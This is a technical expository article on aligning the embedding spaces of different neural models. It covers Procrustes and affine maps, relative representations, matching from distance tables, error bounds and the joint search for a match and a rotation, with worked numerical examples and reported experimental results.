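If the two spaces also differ in size, the ratio of corresponding sides gives the scale. Suppose the landmarks (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3) correspond to (1, 1), (1, 9) and (−5, 1). The first triangle has sides 3, 4 and 5 and the second has sides 6, 8 and 10, so the scale is 2. The point (1, 2) has squared distances 5, 13 and 2 from the landmarks. Doubling the distances multiplies these by 4, to 20, 52 and 8, and solving the linear equations with the new values places the point at (−3, 3).

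With exact data, any one side is enough to find the scale. With noisy data, the ratios of target to source sides differ. If source sides of 3, 4 and 5 became 6.3, 8 and 9.9, the ratios would be 2.10, 2.00 and 1.98. They can be combined by summing the squared sides of each triangle and taking the square root of the ratio of the two sums, which gives 2.01. This equals the ratio of norms that Horn recommends, because the sum of squared distances among n points is n times the sum of their squared distances from the mean. If the ratios differ by more than noise can explain, no similarity transformation fits the landmarks.

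### Why an exact fit to few landmarks overfits

The landmarks of a simplex also determine an affine map, wherever their images are. Every point p is a weighted sum of the landmarks, with weights λ₀, …, λ_d that add up to 1, and the affine map sends p to the same weighted sum of the images. For example, the point (1, 2) has weights 1/12, 1/4 and 2/3 on the three landmarks above.

Such a map passes through every landmark exactly, so its error on the landmarks is zero however noisy they are. The noise appears at the other points instead. If each image has independent noise of variance σ² in every coordinate, the image of p has noise of variance

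σ² (λ₀² + … + λ_d²)

Even for a regular simplex (all sides equal), the sum in brackets is 1 for any point as far from the centre as the landmarks are, so the mapped point is as noisy as a single landmark. In a thin simplex, some weights are large and have opposite signs, which makes the noise worse.

Counting parameters shows what a stricter class of maps gains. In 768 dimensions, a linear map has 768² = 589,824 free parameters, about twice the 294,528 of a rotation. A shift adds 768 to either. A simplex of 769 landmarks supplies 769 × 768 = 590,592 target coordinates, exactly the number of parameters in an affine map. An isometry has half as many, so it cannot follow all of the noise. If the noise is small and independent, the share of its variance that a least-squares fit reproduces on its own landmarks is the number of parameters divided by the number of target coordinates:

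| Known pairs | Affine map | Isometry |
|---|---|---|
| 769 | 100% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 38% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) used about as many landmarks as dimensions in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, which puts their work close to the top row of this table. They trained a classifier on one image or text model's vectors, then tested it on another model's vectors after transforming them with a fitted map. The Procrustes fit scored higher than a least-squares linear map on all nine datasets. On photographs in 100 classes, for example, it scored 0.71 against the linear map's 0.62, while the classifier scored 0.76 on its own model's vectors. The Procrustes fit also beat the orthogonal matrix nearest to the least-squares map on every dataset.

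An affine map did about as well as the Procrustes fit, despite having more parameters. Maiorca and colleagues fitted it by gradient descent instead of solving the equations exactly, which presumably kept it from fitting the noise fully. Ridge regression has a similar effect because it penalises large entries in the matrix. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes ridge regression among its maps between face-recognition models to prevent overfitting when samples are few.

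### How many pairs are enough

Maystre and colleagues measured how many paired documents a Procrustes fit needs in practice. For the 21 pairs formed by seven text-embedding models, they fitted orthogonal matrices to samples of documents that both models had embedded. They then searched one model's documents with the other model's queries. Retrieval improved with sample size and levelled off near 10,000 documents.

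The table above suggests why. At 10,000 pairs, an isometry in 768 dimensions reproduces less than 4% of the noise, so adding pairs can remove very little of the mismatch, and none of the part that no isometry fits.

At this sample size, a linear map also overfits only slightly, but the orthogonal map gave better retrieval in most cases, especially when the queries came from the stronger model. Maystre and colleagues suggest that an orthogonal map preserves the stronger model's geometry, while a linear map distorts it to resemble the weaker model's. When the queries came from the weaker model, the linear map was sometimes better.

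Fewer pairs may be enough if the data occupy few directions. After centring, k independent landmarks determine an orthogonal matrix only on the k-dimensional subspace they span, leaving (d − k)(d − k − 1)/2 parameters free. These parameters have little effect on new data that lie close to that subspace.

Gupta and colleagues fitted a map between image-and-text models to photographs of a few breeds of pet, tested it on the other breeds, and found that accuracy levelled off at only about 10 to 15 breeds. Each breed contributes many photographs, so the fit used far more than 15 pairs. The test is also lenient because it moves images and class names with the same orthogonal matrix. This leaves the dot products between them unchanged, so the matrix affects the result only through the means that the researchers add back afterwards. Better evidence is that a map fitted to pets also brought the two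 models' text vectors much closer together on Caltech-101, a collection of pictures of many kinds of object.

### Relative representations

Moschella and colleagues use landmarks without computing a map. They choose k inputs, which they call anchors, and describe every vector x by its cosine similarities to the anchors' vectors:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, a_k))

This list is the relative representation of x. Each model computes it from its own vectors for the same anchor inputs. Rotations, reflections and changes of scale do not change cosines, so if two spaces differ only in these ways after centring, every input has the same relative representation in both.

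Relative representations are closely related to trilateration. For vectors of length one, the squared distance from x to an anchor a is 2 − 2 cos(x, a), so the list of cosines contains the same information as the distances. If d of the anchors are linearly independent, solving a linear system recovers x.

Gupta and colleagues use the same linear system in a proof about image-and-text models, with texts as the anchors for images. Put the first model's vectors for d texts in the columns of a matrix G and the second model's in G̃. If the two models agree on the dot product of every image with every one of these texts, then Gᵀf(x) = G̃ᵀf̃(x), where f(x) and f̃(x) are their vectors for image x. When G̃ is invertible,

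f̃(x) = (G̃ᵀ)⁻¹Gᵀ f(x)

A single linear map therefore relates all the image vectors. The proof that this map is orthogonal requires images in enough different directions. At d = 768, it needs at least 295,296 images, one for each independent entry of a symmetric d × d matrix, although it uses only 768 texts as anchors.

Moschella and colleagues tested relative representations on the FastText and word2vec vectors mentioned earlier. With 300 random anchors, the average cosine between a word's two representations rose from 0.01 to 0.86. The mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the true counterpart) was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other.

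The anchors need not be exact counterparts. In another test, a classifier learned to tell positive English reviews from negative ones, then judged Spanish reviews embedded by a separate Spanish model. On the raw vectors it scored 44 out of 100. Relative representations raised the score to 83 with machine-translated reviews as anchors, and to 79 with matching sentences from Wikipedia. The classifier scored about 90 on English reviews.

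With this approach, any program that uses the vectors has to be trained on relative representations, whereas a fitted map works with existing programs. Relative representations also scored below the Procrustes fit on all nine datasets in the tests by Maiorca and colleagues. On the photographs in 100 classes, relative representations scored 0.30 and the Procrustes fit scored 0.71.

With fewer anchors than dimensions, a relative representation loses information. In the image tests by Moschella and colleagues, performance dropped most when the classifier was trained on representations from the only model with more dimensions than anchors. Estimating how similar two spaces are takes far fewer anchors. *Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters* (2026) compares a forecasting network with the chaotic three-variable system it predicts. Three anchors gave a fairly reliable estimate of the similarity,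 and the estimates became steadier as the number of anchors rose to 999.

How the anchors were chosen mattered less in the word-embedding tests. Farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen, gave the best ranks, but random anchors were nearly as good.

Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, found more room for improvement. They replace each anchor with a weighted average of several inputs. With equal weights, averaging K inputs divides independent noise by √K. They also replace the cosine with

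s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

where μ is the mean of the space and Σ its covariance matrix. Invertible affine maps do not change this quantity, so it removes stretches as well as rotations and shifts. With 300 anchors, a classifier trained on one type of image network scored 53 on vectors from a very different type when it used random anchors and cosines. With both changes it scored 78, close to the 82 of a classifier trained directly on those vectors.

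The factor Σ⁻¹ amounts to full whitening, which hurt every model in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*. The task may explain the difference, because a classifier can learn to give less weight to uninformative directions, while nearest-neighbour search weights every whitened direction equally.

All these methods depend on knowing which anchor in one space corresponds to which in the other. Even *ReLATE* (2026), which learns the positions of its anchors in an image space and a text space, needs paired images and texts to do so. When *Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters* used anchors that did not correspond, the measured similarity stayed near zero regardless of how many there were.

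### Distance tables without labels

Suppose now that nobody knows which landmark in one space corresponds to which in the other. The distances within each space are still available, and they contain enough information to recover the isometry once the points are in the right order. If ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ = ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖ for all i and j, then some isometry sends every pᵢ to qᵢ, a well-known fact on which Boutin and Kemper build in *Which Point Configurations are Determined by the Distribution of their Pairwise Distances?* (They call this map a rigid motion, but their term includes reflections.) The reason is that distances determine the dot products measured from any one of the points:

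(pᵢ − pₙ)·(pⱼ − pₙ) = ½ (‖pᵢ − pₙ‖² + ‖pⱼ − pₙ‖² − ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖²)

Two sets of vectors with the same Gram matrix differ only by an orthogonal matrix, so we can find the isometry by reordering one table of distances until it equals the other. For n points there are n! possible orders.

Even a list of the distances without any record of which two points each one separates is usually enough to determine the shape. In *On Reconstructing n-Point Configurations from the Distribution of Distances or Areas*, Boutin and Kemper prove that for n ≥ d + 2 points in d dimensions, this list determines almost every arrangement up to an isometry and a relabeling of the points.

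There are exceptions. For example, three points can lie at (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (4, −4), with a fourth at either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Both arrangements have the squared distances 2, 10, 16, 20, 34 and 52, but they are not congruent. They can be distinguished using the full table, which matches each distance to a pair of points. The shortest and longest distances have no point in common in the first arrangement, but share the point (−2, 0) in the second.

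The theorem does not cover the d + 1 points of a simplex when d is 3 or more, and the list of distances can easily fail to determine the simplex's shape. Take a tetrahedron with six edges of slightly different lengths. Because it is nearly regular, the six lengths can be assigned to its edges in any order and still form a tetrahedron. There are 6! = 720 assignments and 4! = 24 ways to name the corners, so 720/24 = 30 different tetrahedra share the same list. Matching such simplices therefore requires the full table of distances.

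### Symmetry and the number of possible matches

If the arrangement of points is symmetric, even the full table of distances does not determine a unique match. A triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 fits onto a copy of itself in only one way, since each corner lies between a different pair of sides. An isosceles triangle fits in two ways and an equilateral one in six. In a regular simplex of n points, all distances are equal, so all n! orderings of the points give the same table. A simplex in 768 dimensions has 769 points, and 769! has 1,888 digits.

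Each of these matches comes with an isometry that fits the landmarks perfectly, but the isometries send other points to different places. Knowing the shape of the landmarks does not settle which isometry is correct. Boutin and Kemper show that the list of distances determines a square, but a square fits onto itself in eight ways. The ambiguity disappears only if other points in the cloud break the symmetry.

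One can also match the spaces by their principal axes, the directions of greatest variance. If the variances within each space are all different, the axes can be paired from largest variance to smallest, without a search through all these orders. But an axis has no preferred direction, so each match leaves a choice of sign. In 768 dimensions this makes 2⁷⁶⁸ possible maps, about 10²³¹. If two variances are equal, those two axes can also turn freely in the plane they share.

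If a cloud is skewed along an axis, the skew determines the missing sign, because the average cube of the coordinates along that axis is positive in one direction and negative in the other. A Gaussian cloud is not skewed. Its mean and covariance determine it completely, and reversing a principal axis changes neither, so all 2⁷⁶⁸ maps fit it equally well. If the Gaussian also has the same variance in every direction, every rotation fits equally well.

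These limits apply to the distribution, not to a particular sample from it. A thousand points drawn from a round Gaussian almost certainly have no symmetry, so someone with a rotated copy of them could match the points by their distances. But two separate samples share only the distribution, which is round and so contains no information about the rotation. Embedding translation starts from separate samples, so it depends on the distribution being irregular.

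### Matching points that are far apart

Soon after the release of vec2vec, Jack Morris, the paper's last author, answered questions about it on the forum Hacker News. One commenter compared the problem to aligning two globes by their continents. The commenter suggested starting with a set of points as far from each other as possible, essentially a simplex, and then pairing the two sets with Sinkhorn scaling, which turns a table of scores into a soft match. The commenter also warned that perfect symmetries would make any such attempt fail.

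The warning applies to the suggestion itself, because points chosen to be far apart tend towards a regular simplex. For k vectors of length one,

0 ≤ ‖x₁ + … + x_k‖² = k + Σᵢ≠ⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ

so the average dot product between two of them is at least −1/(k − 1). The closest two are therefore at most √(2k/(k − 1)) apart. They reach this limit only when all the distances are equal. Pushing the closest points as far apart as possible makes the simplex regular and removes the differences by which one could match it.

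High dimensions make this worse because random directions are nearly equidistant. In 768 dimensions, the distances between random unit vectors average about 1.414, with a standard deviation of about 0.026. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, so their distances vary more, but choosing mutually distant points discards much of that variation.

When a triangle's sides are nearly equal, noise can make a wrong match fit better than the correct one. Suppose the side lengths differ between two models by +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. Sides of 3, 4 and 5 in the first model become 3.2, 3.9 and 4.9 in the second. The correct match has a total squared difference of 0.06, and the best wrong match has 1.46. With the same noise, sides of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 become 5.1, 4.9 and 5.0. The correct match still has a total squared difference of 0.06, but a wrong match has a difference of zero.

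With more landmarks, small differences can add up. Without noise, exchanging landmarks i and j in the match increases the total squared difference between the two distance tables by

2 Σₖ (dᵢₖ − dⱼₖ)²

where dᵢₖ is the distance between landmarks i and k, and the sum runs over the other landmarks. With hundreds of them, this may be large enough to detect even in a nearly regular simplex. It requires both models to agree on the small differences, however, and the nearer the distances are to equal, the less there is to agree on.

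The two sets of distant points also may not correspond. The most distant points are often unusual inputs, and an input that is unusual in one model's embedding space may not be unusual in the other's. In embedding translation, the chosen points have no exact counterparts. Cluster centres are more promising landmarks, because each averages many points and similar clusters may appear in both samples.

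Widely spaced landmarks are therefore useful for locating points but poor for finding a match. Farthest-point sampling worked well for Moschella and colleagues because they already knew which anchors corresponded. When the correspondence is unknown, the landmarks need to be spread in every direction and have clearly unequal distances between them, as in a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5.

### What a few known pairs add

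Morris recalled that an MIT professor who works on similar geometric problems declined to join the project because the professor was certain it would need at least a little paired data. The professor would have been right if the cloud were symmetric. The commenter on Hacker News similarly wrote that without pairs, a method has to rely on "small deviations from symmetry to anchor the orientation".

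A few known pairs can be enough to fix the map when unpaired data have already narrowed the choice. Suppose the principal axes of two 768-dimensional spaces match and only their signs are unknown. One pair then identifies the right combination of signs out of 2⁷⁶⁸, because comparing the signs of the two vectors' coordinates shows which axes are flipped. This works only if there is no noise and no coordinate is zero. With noise, the signs of small coordinates are unreliable, so each axis's sign has to be decided by a majority over several pairs. Without the unpaired data, determining an orthogonal matrix in 768 dimensions would take 768 independent pairs.

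Morris said the vec2vec team had not tested the effect of adding a few pairs, but that other papers reported large gains from as few as five. *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026) uses 100 to 500 pairs and much larger unpaired collections from both models. Its method builds a common coordinate system, finds a match in it, and then trains a model to reproduce that match and extend it to new inputs.

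## How well a rotation fits when distances agree only roughly

If two sets of points have exactly the same Gram matrix, some orthogonal matrix maps one set exactly onto the other. The Gram matrices of two trained models never match exactly. One model might give two sentences a dot product of 0.71 and the other 0.74, and the discrepancy differs from pair to pair. Maystre and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of the best orthogonal matrix when the discrepancies are small.

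As before, the rows of X and Y hold the two models' vectors for the same n inputs, in d dimensions. The vectors need not be centred. Suppose the Gram matrices differ by at most ε in the norm ‖·‖ used above, called the Frobenius norm:

‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖ ≤ ε

Then the Procrustes fit Q satisfies

‖XQ − Y‖ ≤ (2d)^(1/4) √ε

Averages are easier to interpret than these totals. Let δ be the root-mean-square difference between a dot product in one model and the same dot product in the other, over all n² entries of the Gram matrix. Then ε = nδ. Squaring the bound and dividing by n gives

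(1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢQ − yᵢ‖² ≤ √(2d) δ

The average squared distance remaining after the fit depends only on the dimension and on how closely the dot products agree, not on the number of inputs.

### From Gram matrices back to points

The proof extends a simple fact about numbers. If a and b are not negative, then |a − b| ≤ a + b, and so

(a − b)² ≤ |a − b| (a + b) = |a² − b²|

Two nonnegative numbers whose squares differ by at most ε differ by at most √ε. In the theorem, the Gram matrix XXᵀ takes the place of the square. Its square root, written |X|, is the only symmetric n × n matrix without negative eigenvalues whose square is XXᵀ.

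The Powers–Størmer–Kittaneh inequality does for these matrices what the line above does for numbers. If s₁, s₂, … are the singular values of |X| − |Y|, then

√(s₁⁴ + s₂⁴ + …) ≤ ‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖ ≤ ε

The quantity of interest is the sum of squares, s₁² + s₂² + …, because it equals ‖|X| − |Y|‖². Both |X| and |Y| have rank at most d, so their difference has at most 2d singular values that are not zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of 2d squares is at most √(2d) times the square root of the sum of the fourth powers. Hence

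‖|X| − |Y|‖² ≤ √(2d) ε

It remains to return from |X| and |Y| to the original points. The rows of |X| are n points in n dimensions with the same Gram matrix as the rows of X, XXᵀ, so they form the same arrangement in a larger space. The same is true of |Y| and Y. The inequality above bounds the squared error between |X| and |Y| without any rotation, so the error under the best orthogonal matrix in n dimensions is also within that bound.

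The extra dimensions turn out to be of no help. A Procrustes fit leaves an error of ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(Σ), and adding columns of zeros to X and Y only adds zeros to the singular values in Σ. An orthogonal matrix in d dimensions therefore achieves the same error, which proves the theorem. (Maystre and colleagues take a different route here. They show that one can choose the best n-dimensional matrix so that the remaining difference has rank at most d.)

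### A case that reaches the bound

Suppose that d = 1 and that the first model places two inputs at 1, while the second places them at 1 and −1. The dot product between the inputs is 1 in the first model and −1 in the second. The two Gram matrices therefore differ by 2 in two entries, so ε = √(2² + 2²) = 2√2. The only orthogonal maps of a line are the identity and the flip, and each matches one input exactly and leaves the other 2 away, for a total error of 2. The bound is also 2^(1/4) × √(2√2) = 2, so the constant 2^(1/4) cannot be made smaller.

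Repeating this arrangement on each of d perpendicular axes gives an example in any dimension. For d = 768, it has 1,536 inputs, all with vectors of length one. The dot products differ only for 768 pairs of inputs, which have identical vectors in one model and opposite vectors in the other. Almost all the other dot products are zero in both models, and δ is only 0.051. Yet the mean cosine after alignment is exactly zero for every orthogonal matrix.

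### What the bound guarantees

For vectors of length one, this limit on the squared distance means that the mean cosine after the fit is at least 1 − √(2d) δ/2:

| Typical dot-product error δ | d = 384 | d = 768 | d = 1,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0 |

At 768 dimensions, an error of 0.01 still guarantees a mean cosine of 0.80, but an error of 0.05 guarantees almost nothing. (The Procrustes fit never gives a negative mean cosine, since its trace is a sum of singular values.)

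Even a mean cosine of 0.80 can be a weak guarantee for raw vectors. If the vectors share a large common component, a map can reach that value and still distinguish the inputs no better than chance.

Search depends instead on the dot products between a mapped source vector and the target vectors of other inputs. For vectors of length one, Maystre and colleagues show that the mean squared difference between these dot products and either model's own dot products is also at most √(2d) δ. With δ = 0.01 and d = 768, this allows a typical error of up to 0.63, which is far too much for ranking search results. The bound is this large because it covers the case where all target vectors lie along one line. If they are spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, the same argument gives a bound 768 times smaller, and the typical error is at most 0.023. Real embeddings lie somewhere between these extremes.

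### Earlier bounds

Previous results depended on the shape of the source data. For small ε, *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration* bounds ‖XQ − Y‖ by (1 + √2) ε/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of X. Tu and colleagues found a bound of the same form in 2016, and *The generalized orthogonal Procrustes problem in the high noise regime* (2019) improved its constant to an essentially optimal value.

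These bounds are of little use when the data hardly vary in some direction, because σ is then close to zero. *Perturbation Bounds* conjectured that as σ shrinks, the dependence on ε changes smoothly from ε to √ε. Maystre and colleagues settled this with a theorem that does not involve σ.

The older bound is still tighter for some data. For vectors of length one spread evenly over 768 dimensions, with δ = 0.0005, the older bound limits the average squared distance to about 0.001 and the new one to about 0.02. With δ = 0.01, the new bound is tighter, giving 0.39 where the general form of the older one gives 0.65. The older bound doesn't normally worsen as the number of inputs grows, because σ² grows in proportion to that number and cancels the effect. Maystre and colleagues write that it does worsen, which is true if σ stays fixed.

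*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves a similar bound for centred data. It also considers assigning a random number to every input and fitting a simple linear readout (a weighted sum of the coordinates) to those numbers in each model. Averaged over many assignments, the squared difference between the two readouts' outputs is proportional to the squared difference between the Gram matrices, ‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖². A small ε therefore means that linear readouts extract much the same information from both models. A good Procrustes fit guarantees similar readouts, but the converse is guaranteed only if the data have a low participation ratio, a measure of how many directions the variance effectively occupies.

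### Measured distances

Maystre and colleagues compared the bound with the actual Procrustes distances for 21 pairs of text-embedding models. All the distances were well below the bound, but they grew with the dot-product error roughly as the theory suggests.

The gap is unsurprising because the worst case requires one model to give two inputs the same vector and the other to give them opposite vectors, which training on ordinary text is unlikely to produce. Real embeddings may also occupy fewer dimensions than the space has. If the vectors of both models lay in 50-dimensional subspaces, the factor √(2d) would fall from 39 to 10, and an error of 0.01 would guarantee a mean cosine of 0.95. The bound explains why roughly equal dot products lead to a reasonable fit, but one has to measure how good the fit is on held-out inputs.

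### Queries from one model, documents from another

A rotation may fit well and still be worse than a map with more freedom. Maystre and colleagues tested this with seven text models on three retrieval tasks. The queries are questions that need information from several documents in the first task, factual claims to check in the second, and questions about COVID-19 research in the third. Each task's collection has about 160,000 to 230,000 documents. The score, nDCG@10, is higher when more of the first ten results are relevant and when the relevant ones rank nearer the top.

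Search across models worked when an orthogonal matrix mapped the queries into the documents' space, but failed almost completely without it. The matrix was fitted to 10,000 documents, after padding the shorter vectors with zeros where the dimensions differed. On two of the three tasks, using a stronger query model could substantially improve the results even though the document vectors still came from the weaker model.

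As noted earlier, the orthogonal matrix usually retrieved better than an unrestricted linear map, though not always when the query model was the weaker one. (A rotation also beat a linear map in the same researchers' experiment with film recommendations.)

A short calculation shows why it matters which model is stronger. Let x be the query model's own vector for a document, and write the document vector in the database as y = xQ + e, where e is whatever the rotation fails to explain. The score for a query q is then

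(qQ)·y = q·x + (qQ)·e

The first term is the score that the query model would give if it had also embedded the document. If the query model is the stronger one, the rotation therefore keeps the stronger model's score and adds an error. A least-squares map instead predicts the vector that the document model would have given the query, so the more accurate it is, the more the search resembles one run entirely on the weaker model. If the query model is the weaker one, its scores are less worth keeping, and a closer fit to the stronger model's space can improve the search.

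### Autoencoders favour a linear map

Lähner and Moeller, in *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained pairs of autoencoders on handwritten digits, encoded test images with one network, mapped the vectors, and decoded them with the other network. They compared a rigid motion with a linear map, fitting both to the whole training set. The table gives the reconstruction error on test images:

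| Dimension of the encoding | No transfer | Rigid map | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.646 | 0.899 | 0.795 |
| 10 | 0.514 | 0.704 | 0.549 |
| 50 | 0.476 | 0.536 | 0.485 |
| 150 | 0.472 | 0.487 | 0.474 |

The linear map did better than the rigid map for every number of dimensions tested. In 50 dimensions, its error came within 0.009 of the error without transfer, while the rigid map's error was 0.060 away.

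These results are hard to carry over to embedding models, because an autoencoder's training does not fix the angles between its vectors. If the encoder ends with a linear layer and the decoder begins with one, the encoder can stretch the space and the decoder can undo the stretch without changing the loss. Losses based on dot products between embeddings do not allow this. The test also directly rewards a low squared error, since decoding depends on each vector being in the right place, while a search works as long as the right candidate is closest. The rigid map also had no scale factor, so some of its disadvantage may come from a difference in size.

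Lähner and Moeller also tried a small neural network as the map. The larger versions did better than the linear map in 2 and 10 dimensions, but every version did worse in 150 dimensions. The networks also did poorly with few known pairs. With 100 dimensions and 200 pairs, the error was 0.480 for the linear map, 0.522 for the rigid map and at least 0.625 for the networks. The shortage of pairs had little effect on the linear map, presumably because that map left very little noise to overfit.

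According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), Csiszárik and colleagues found in 2021 that a Procrustes fit aligned the later layers of convolutional networks with different starting weights as accurately as a general linear map.

### Lower squared error, worse retrieval

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, measured squared error and retrieval side by side. They used nine language models, each trained on a single language, and about 5,000 translated sentences per pair of languages. They fitted the maps to 80% of the sentences and tested them on the rest. These are the averages over the 36 pairs of languages:

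| Map | Top-1 accuracy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 2.258 |
| Orthogonal | 0.887 | 0.689 |
| Affine | 0.814 | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 0.809 | 0.456 |

The affine map had the lowest squared error on held-out sentences, but the orthogonal matrix found the right sentence more often. The orthogonal matrix's lead grew when Zhou and colleagues made the test harder by adding the training sentences to the candidates (0.775 against 0.663). Overfitting does not fully explain this, because the affine map had lower error on held-out sentences and the researchers had tuned a ridge penalty to limit overfitting.

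Least squares can lower the error by shrinking some directions more than others, but this changes the angles that a cosine search depends on, so a lower error may not improve the search.

A single coordinate shows how shrinking can hurt. Suppose that three candidates lie at −1, 0 and 1 and that each is equally likely to be the right one. Their variance is 2/3. The source value is the true value plus noise of variance 1. Least squares multiplies the source value by

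(2/3) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.4

which reduces the mean squared error from 1 to 0.4. But a source value of 1 now becomes 0.4, and the nearest candidate is 0 instead of 1. If the noise is Gaussian, the most likely candidate is the one nearest to the original value, before any shrinking. The best estimate of a position is therefore not the best choice among candidates.

In high-dimensional spaces, a fitted linear map shrinks the noisy directions most. If the details that separate similar sentences lie in those directions, the map suppresses information needed for the search. Normalising the vectors afterwards does not restore it, because the directions have shrunk by different amounts. A rotation, even with a scale factor, stretches or shrinks every direction equally.

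In Gupta and colleagues' experiments with images and texts, looser maps fitted the images better but the texts worse. Images and texts occupy largely separate regions of the space in such models, so a linear map fitted to images is poorly constrained where the texts lie.

Gupta and colleagues also prove that retrieval can be perfect even when the fit is imperfect, with a mean cosine well below 1. They split each class name's vector into a part that the images determine and a remainder. If the determined parts are far enough apart relative to the interference from the remainders, every mapped class name is closest to its own counterpart in the other model.

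### Face recognition: one study, both outcomes

*Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* contains cases where each kind of map wins clearly. It compares networks trained on faces with general-purpose image networks. One of its datasets, CFP, has controlled photographs of 500 people, and another, LFW, has news photographs of 5,749 people. The table gives the percentage of faces for which the nearest match showed the right person. Both maps were fitted to CFP and then tested either on other people from CFP or on LFW:

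| Networks | CFP, orthogonal | CFP, linear | LFW, orthogonal | LFW, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace → AdaFace | 98.5 | 97.6 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| AdaFace → KPRPE | 78.0 | 83.7 | 94.5 | 89.3 |
| KPRPE → MagFace | 76.7 | 82.3 | 95.1 | 86.8 |
| DINOv2 → ViT | 81.6 | 84.8 | 56.1 | 51.0 |
| Florence-2 → Kosmos-2 | 54.3 | 92.1 | 14.8 | 58.6 |
| SAM → InternVL3 | 11.5 | 63.6 | 0.4 | 4.1 |

In three of these pairs, the linear map did better than the orthogonal matrix on CFP but worse on LFW. It had evidently fitted features of the CFP photographs that did not carry over to the news photographs in LFW. Across the eight pairs that the study reports in both settings, the linear map did better on CFP in five, and the orthogonal matrix did better on LFW in six.

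In the last two rows, by contrast, the linear map did much better than the rotation in both settings, although neither map worked well for SAM on LFW. SAM was trained to outline objects, so there is little reason to expect its geometry to resemble that of a network trained on images and text. If one space is stretched relative to the other, a rotation cannot correct the difference, however much data is used to fit it.

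Which map is most accurate also depends on the amount of training data. With a tenth of the training set, the orthogonal matrix and ridge regression were both more than 70% accurate, while the plain linear map overfitted. With enough data, the linear map was more accurate than both.

The better map can depend on the task, even for the same networks and photographs. For KPRPE to MagFace on CFP, the linear map was better at finding the right person in a list, but the orthogonal matrix was better at telling whether two photographs showed the same person. With a threshold that wrongly accepted 1% of pairs showing different people, the orthogonal matrix correctly accepted 58% of genuine pairs and the linear map 52%.

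### Why a low linear error can mislead

A linear map's error also depends on which model is mapped into the other. In *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders*, Chan, Boumasmoud and colleagues fitted affine maps between 27 text models, 25 of which were copies of BERT that differed only in random seed. Some models were easier to map into than others, whichever model the vectors came from. On three of the datasets, the easier targets tended to have a lower rank, meaning their vectors occupied fewer independent directions.

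A low error from an affine map can therefore mean that the target contains little information. If the target model gives every input the same vector, an affine map fits it perfectly by discarding the source. A rotation cannot discard the source. Its error is the same in both directions, since ‖XQ − Y‖ = ‖X − YQᵀ‖, and after centring, its error against a constant target is the entire spread of the source.

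## Searching for the match and the rotation together

When nobody knows which row of Y belongs to which row of X, the match is a second unknown alongside the rotation. A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in every row and every column and zeros elsewhere, so PY contains the rows of Y in a different order. For centred data of equal dimension, the joint problem is to minimise

‖XQ − PY‖²

over every permutation matrix P and every orthogonal matrix Q.

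The match and the rotation are each easy to find once the other is known. The Procrustes formula gives the rotation for a known match. Finding the match for a known rotation is a linear assignment problem. The squared distances from every rotated source point to every target point form a table, and the task is to choose one entry in each row and column so that the total is as small as possible. The Hungarian algorithm solves this exactly in a number of steps proportional to n³.

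The joint problem has no such solution. There are n! possible matches, and the problem is non-convex, so a search that only ever lowers the error can stop at a wrong answer. (If the cloud is symmetric, several answers fit equally well and no search can choose between them.)

### Alternating between match and rotation

Besl and McKay published iterative closest point in 1992 for three-dimensional shapes. It starts from a guess at the rotation and repeats two steps:

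1. Pair each rotated source point with the nearest target point.
2. Fit a new rotation to these pairs with the Procrustes formula.

The search stops when the pairs no longer change. Each round takes about n² distance computations. The search can match several source points to the same target, so a poor start may match much of the source cloud to a few targets and leave the rest unused.

Wasserstein Procrustes replaces the first step with linear assignment, which matches every target point to exactly one source point. It is named after the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two sets of points are under the best match between them. Each round takes about n³ operations. Both steps minimise the error of the joint problem, one over the match and the other over the rotation, so the error never rises. There are finitely many matches, so the search must stop, but it may stop at a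 wrong match.

A triangle is enough to show this. Take the corners A = (−4, −3), B = (8, −3) and C = (−4, 6), which have their mean at the origin and sides of 9, 12 and 15. Let the target be an exact copy in the same position, so that the correct answer is to match each corner with itself and not rotate at all. Here is Wasserstein Procrustes from two starting rotations, both anticlockwise:

| Step | Start at 40° | Start at 100° |
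|---|---|---|
| First match | A→A, B→B, C→C | A→B, B→C, C→A |
| Error with this match | 70.2 | 61.2 |
| Rotation from the Procrustes fit | 0° | 125° |
| Error after the fit | 0 | 37.0 |
| Next match | Unchanged | Unchanged |

From a 40° start, the first match is correct, and one Procrustes fit removes all the error. From 100°, each corner lands nearest to the wrong target. The best rotation for that match leaves every corner nearest to the same wrong target, so the search stops. From each start, iterative closest point produces the same matches and rotations as this search. The error after the first match is lower from 100° than from 40°, so it can't be used to identify the bad start.

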